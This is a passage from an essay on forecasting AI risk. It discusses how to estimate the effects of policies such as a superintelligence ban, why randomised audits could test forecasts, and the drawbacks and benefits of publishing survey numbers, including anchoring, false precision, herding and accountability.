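One solution is to ask separately about worlds with and without the accident. In the example, the forecaster would say the law lowers the risk from 20% to 10% after an accident and from 2% to 1% without one, and both answers give an r of 50%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues instead told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it. They asked for the right quantity, but nobody can check the answers, because we never observe what would have happened if the government had chosen otherwise.

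A regulator could test disagreements about smaller measures by choosing at random where to apply them, though this would not work for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If the regulator drew lots to decide which companies to audit this year, being audited would not be a sign of how dangerous a company was. Any difference between a person's forecasts for audited and unaudited companies would then reflect the effect they expected the audit to have, and the results would show whose forecasts were right.

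### The effects of publishing numbers

Publishing estimates has drawbacks, even if they are reliable enough for policy. One is anchoring, in which people stay too close to a figure they have just seen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues suggest this may have happened in their own survey, because their website prominently displayed past economic data. That could help explain why the forecasts stayed so close to historical experience.

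A published figure can also look more exact than it is. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% came from a group whose answers differed by a factor of 20,000. The institute made a more basic mistake when it reported a forecast from its expert panel. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that progress will not be rapid. The institute corrected its report after online critics pointed out the error.

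Published numbers might also harden opinions, since people may not want to abandon an estimate that others associate with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* found little sign of this, as none of the concerned participants raised their estimates and more sceptics moved up than down. But it identified participants only by aliases, so they had less to lose by changing their estimates than a senator who has publicly put the risk at 1% would have by changing to 10%.

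Many people may adopt the figure that their own side uses. One of the most informative questions for both groups in the study was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would signal important new evidence. But if people copy a published average, the next survey will seem to confirm it without adding any new information. Copying would also make the median forecast less useful. In the tournament, the median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, an advantage that depends on people making different mistakes. Surveys can reduce the problem by collecting each person's estimate before showing them anyone else's.

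The main benefit of publishing numbers is that it makes forecasters accountable. If the superforecasters had only said that rapid AI progress was unlikely, nobody could have shown how badly they underestimated it. The institute's critics could find the error about its panel because the institute had published the wording of the question. Accountability is much weaker for forecasts of extinction, since nobody can score them.

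In disputes of that kind, a break-even probability has an advantage over a risk estimate because anyone can check the arithmetic today. But readers may mistake it for a forecast. Someone who hears that a programme "breaks even at 1%" may later think that experts put the risk at 1%. Analysts can make this less likely by first asking readers for their own estimates and then showing how the break-even figure changes with r, L, C and S.
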